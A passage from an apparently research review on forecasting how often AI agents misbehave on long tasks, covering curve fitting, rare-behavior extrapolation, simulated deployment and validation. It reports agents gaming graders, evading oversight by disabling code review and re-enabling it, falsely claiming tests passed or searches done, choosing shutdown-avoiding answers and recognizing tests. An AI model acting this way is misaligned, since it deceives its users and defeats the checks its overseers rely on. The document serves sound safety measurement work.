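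These predictions also assume the 5% and 10% are exact. If each figure came from 500 independent runs, the logistic curve's 95% confidence interval would be about 12% to 47% at 32 hours and 20% to 95% at 1,024 hours, even if the logistic shape were correct.

Researchers could test part of the switch model without long tasks. The model predicts a misbehavior rate of 40% on short tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, like some of the unfair problems in EvilGenie. If the agent misbehaved in 80% of those, the ceiling of 40% would be wrong. A rate near 40% would be weaker evidence about the ceiling, because an agent stuck for days may behave differently from one stuck for ten minutes.

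### New tasks and new benchmarks

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted which coding tasks agents would solve, using only properties of the tasks. They fitted a Rasch model to published results to estimate each task's difficulty, then trained a regression to predict difficulty from a task's features and applied it to unseen tasks. The features came from the problem statement, existing code, tests and reference solution. Some were ratings by a language model, such as how much specialist knowledge the task requires, and others were embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the text.

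The predictions are scored by AUROC, a measure of ranking quality on which random guessing scores 0.5. The baseline used only average success rates from the training data, without any task features. The last column gives an upper limit, from a Rasch model fitted to all the results, including the ones to be predicted.

| Prediction | Baseline | Task features | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
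| New tasks, SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| New tasks, GSO | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| New tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| New benchmark, SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| New benchmark, GSO | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

For new tasks from a familiar benchmark, the features closed between 30% and 54% of the gap between the baseline and the upper limit. For a benchmark left out of the training data, the best set of features closed a little under 40% of that gap. Ge and colleagues call these predictions for new benchmarks a coarse first estimate.

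GSO is a very hard benchmark in which agents have to make programs almost as fast as an expert did. The AUROC on GSO shows that the features help rank attempts within the benchmark, but not that they can be used to predict how hard it is overall, because AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. If the regression had underestimated the difficulty of every GSO task by the same amount, all the predicted success rates would have been too high and the AUROC would have stayed the same.

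The same method could predict misbehavior if the features described ways to cheat, such as whether the agent can read the grading code. A few results suggest that it would predict misbehavior less well than it predicts success. In SpecBench, code size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap between visible and hidden test results, and Thaman's agents cheated about one-eighth as often once the grading files were protected. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that propensity ratings raised AUROC by only about 0.02 on unseen benchmarks, and their study measured right and wrong answers rather than violations.

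Predictions for new agents may also transfer less well. Ge and colleagues gave each language model and each scaffold its own ability score and added the two. This method reached an AUROC of 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.92 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for unseen combinations, close to the upper limit. It is doubtful that simple addition would work for misbehavior, because the same scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so in Gringras's experiments.

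### How modeling choices change time horizons

Time horizon estimates depend more on the fitting method when they fall near the end of the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares the usual logistic fit with eleven alternatives, including Weibull curves, splines and rolling averages. For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model METR had measured at the time, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. The choice of method mattered less for weaker models, whose horizons were well inside the range of task lengths.

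METR also tested how well each curve predicts results on families of similar tasks left out of the fitting. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, and the Weibull curve and several others came close. This test helps choose a curve within the range of the data, but it can't settle which curve is right for longer tasks, because curves with similar errors on the held-out families still give different horizons.

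Nguyen and Fithian improved on the shared-slope curve by letting the relation between difficulty and task length bend. Their estimates predicted better than it did on all 12 of their accuracy measures, again with whole families held out. Much of the gain was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the bend occurs and there are plenty of tasks. They see no reason why the nearly straight relation on the longer tasks should continue beyond them. If difficulty rises steeply or levels off past the longest tested length, checks on the existing tasks will not detect it.

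A few results on very easy tasks can also change the estimate for very hard ones. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The estimate fell even though the model's record improved, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

False alarms would cause a similar problem for misbehavior curves. Suppose a monitoring program wrongly flags 1% of honest runs at every length. This could triple the measured rate on short tasks where the true rate is 0.5%, but would hardly change it on long tasks where the true rate is 20%. The fitted curve would be too flat and predict too little misbehavior on even longer tasks.

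Errors in task length also make the misbehavior rate appear to rise more slowly with length than it does. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore likely to be shorter than recorded. If so, a misbehavior rate recorded for 32-hour tasks may actually be the rate for 20-hour tasks, and the rate for true 32-hour tasks would be higher.

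There are also few very long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because it scored high on a handful of AI research problems. METR now marks measurements above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable.

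Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, which is another source of error. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted an item response model that allows for these differences. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI models as a typical task 4.7 times as long. The 80% horizon therefore depends on which tasks it describes. Moss's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but less than a minute when the success rate is averaged over all tasks of a given length.

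The second figure is probably too low. A statistician who works with METR replied that the estimated spread includes errors in guessed human completion times, and that the statistician's own similar model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, rather than many times shorter. But differences between tasks of equal length also matter for misbehavior, because they raise the average rate above the typical one, from 4% to about 6% in the earlier example with a residual.

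Moss also fitted four types of curve to the growth of ability over time. All four fit past models about equally well but gave very different predictions for future ones. A forecast of misbehavior by next year's agents would need both a growth curve and a curve for task length, so it would combine the uncertainty in both.

### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

A language model that shows no misbehavior when a company tests it on 1,000 prompts may still misbehave after release, when users send millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small set of prompts to predict the worst result in a much larger set.

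They start from a prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behavior. A prompt with $p = 0.001$ will usually look harmless in a single test, but researchers can still measure the probability by sampling many responses or, for a fixed response, by calculating it directly. They convert each probability into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

and assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

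For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability $p$ of 0.01%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 0.1%. Then $-\ln p$ drops by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. The method assumes that it drops by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The riskiest prompt would therefore have a probability of about 0.6% in 10,000 prompts and 2% in 100,000.

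The forecasts were useful but rough. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst result from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also generated 100,000 system prompts that set up Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an assistant for different jobs, then asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They forecast how many system prompts would lead it to choose the misaligned answer, and were off by a factor of about 11 on average. A simpler method that assumed scores were normally distributed was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

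This method predicts what happens with more prompts of the same kind. A larger sample of one-hour tasks will contain riskier one-hour tasks, but no week-long ones. Jones and colleagues did not test whether the predictions hold when the kind of prompt changes, and they note that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect behavior in open-ended situations.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains how the forecast can fail even without such a change. The straight line has to continue as far as the forecast extends, but for many common distributions it does not. The small sample also has to include the kinds of tasks that produce the highest scores. If one task in 5,000 gives the agent an administrator's password, a sample of 500 will probably contain none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about 20. In a test with natural prompts, the highest scores in deployment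 were above the fitted line, so the forecast was too low.

Better measurement can reduce the need to extrapolate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a harmful response to a given prompt, even when it is about 1 in 10,000, using only 500 samples. Ordinary sampling of that size would usually find no harmful responses. The method changes the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, then weights each response to correct for the change. For agents, this would probably work best on single decisions. Over a long run, small differences between the altered and original models would multiply at every step, and a few runs with huge weights could dominate the estimate.

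### Replaying production conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, compares forecasts of misbehavior with what happened after release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last response and had the new model write another. A language model checked the new responses for 20 kinds of unwanted behavior, from sexual content to lying about tool use. The researchers used the share of bad responses as the forecast for the new model.

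For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. In a comparison of 13 cases where a rate changed by at least half, their method predicted the direction of change correctly 12 times, while tests on deliberately difficult prompts did so 7 times.

Across three models, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. However, behaviors that are common in one model tend to be common in the next, so assuming that nothing changes would probably also give a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least half, it was more accurate in 8. A misbehavior curve should be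 compared in the same way with the assumption that longer tasks have the same rate as the longest tested ones. If the curve is no more accurate, it adds nothing to the forecast.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

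This matters more for agents, whose actions depend on files, programs and websites. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate tool responses for internal coding runs at OpenAI. When this model had the original run, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services, a second language model could no longer tell the simulated continuations from real ones. The second model chose the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% when the first model lacked these aids.

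Replaying recorded runs could also help estimate hazard rates. Researchers could stop the runs at step 20 and step 200, have an agent continue from each point many times, and compare how often its next action breaks a rule. But the recorded runs come from tasks that people gave to earlier agents. If a new agent can do much longer work, users will give it tasks that are missing from the records.

Predictions can be less accurate when the tasks differ in kind from those in the data used to make them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the method with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, the predicted rates were within about a factor of three of the real ones. For six kinds of misbehavior connected with agentic work, such as misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times larger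 than for the others. A few extreme cases probably account for much of that ratio, since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11. Even so, the predictions were least accurate for these six behaviors, and the older chats contain few long tasks with tools.

### Rates in real coding sessions

SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions with coding agents, provides another check. In 1.9% of sessions, there was a severe case of monitor evasion, meaning that the agent weakened or bypassed a check on its own work. In one case, an agent switched off the review requirement for a shared code base, merged its changes and switched the requirement back on. Another 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling, such as a false report that tests had passed.

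Two language models helped identify these cases, one by judging them and the other by arguing against each severe finding. The rates are hard to apply to other users. One user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user had written unusually explicit rules for code review. Many other sessions had no review to evade, so the rate among sessions with a review must be higher than 1.9%.

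These figures are compatible with METR's finding of cheating in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours. They cover different behavior, include only severe cases, and are calculated over all sessions, most of which may have been short.

To compare a misbehavior curve with a field rate, we have to average the curve over the tasks people give to agents. Suppose 90% of sessions involve a 15-minute task, 9% a four-hour task and 1% a 32-hour task. The logistic curve from the earlier example gives misbehavior rates of 2.4%, 10% and 25% for these lengths, and an overall rate of 3.3%. If the true rate on 32-hour tasks were 50% instead, the overall rate would rise only to 3.6%. A forecast can therefore be close to the field rate even if it is far too low for long tasks.

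### Testing a forecast on longer tasks

A direct test would fit a curve to short tasks and compare its predictions with results on longer ones. Random splits are not enough, because they put tasks of every length into both the fitting set and the test set. In the invented example, researchers would fit the curve on tasks of up to four hours and record a forecast for 32-hour tasks before running them. They should also leave whole families of similar tasks out of the fitting, because the agent's behavior on a near-copy could make the forecast look better than it is.

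The registered forecast should include a single rate, a range, and the rules for labeling misbehavior. It should also include forecasts based on simpler assumptions, such as that the rate stays at 10%, as on the four-hour tasks, or that the risk per opportunity to misbehave stays the same. Without labeling rules fixed in advance, a researcher who knows the forecast could decide doubtful cases in its favor.

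Suppose the researchers then take 30 tasks of 32 hours and run each one ten times. If the true rate is 25%, they will see misbehavior in about 75 runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be 2.5 percentage points. But runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, the 300 runs give only as much information as about 81 independent ones, and the standard error is almost 5 points. An observed rate of 25% would still be enough to reject an unchanged rate of 10%.

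This is not enough to choose between the three curves, which all predict 25% to 27%, so the researchers need tasks for which the curves' predictions differ. At 256 hours, the same number of runs would probably separate the switch model (36%) from the Weibull curve (60%), but the logistic curve (51%) would be harder to distinguish from the Weibull. Such tasks exist, for example in SWE-Marathon, but running them hundreds of times is expensive. A cheaper first test would use a weaker agent. For an agent with a 15-minute time horizon, a four-hour task is already 16 times that long. An accurate forecast for this agent would support the method, though a stronger agent might still behave differently.

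The results should show calibration as well as ranking. A forecast is calibrated if misbehavior occurs in about 5% of the runs to which it gives a 5% risk, and likewise for other percentages. A forecast can rank runs well and still be badly wrong about the rates. For example, if it gives 1% for short tasks and 2% for long ones, but the true rates are 10% and 20%, it has the same AUROC as a forecast that gives the true rates. A table of predicted and observed rates for each range of task lengths would reveal the error.

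A single score for the whole forecast is also useful, but some scores change little when the forecast for a rare event is wrong. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. If the true rate is 4%, forecasting 2% makes the expected Brier score only 1% worse than forecasting 4%. The expected log score, which uses the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, gets about 5% worse. Williams and colleagues used a log score for their registered comparisons.

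Nguyen and Fithian also use a score for decisions at a fixed cutoff, which would suit a company that lets an agent work unsupervised only if the risk is below 5%. With that cutoff, the penalty is 0.95 points if a run misbehaves despite a predicted risk below 5%, and 0.05 points if it does not misbehave despite a higher predicted risk. One missed violation therefore counts as much as 19 false alarms.

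Even a well-calibrated forecast for test tasks may not apply to real work if agents recognize the tests. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, when asked, identified 99% to 100% of runs from standard evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. Researchers could check for this problem by comparing misbehavior on short test tasks with misbehavior in recorded user sessions of similar length and kind. If the difference is large, forecasts for long tasks would have to account for it, and researchers would also have to extrapolate its size at those lengths.
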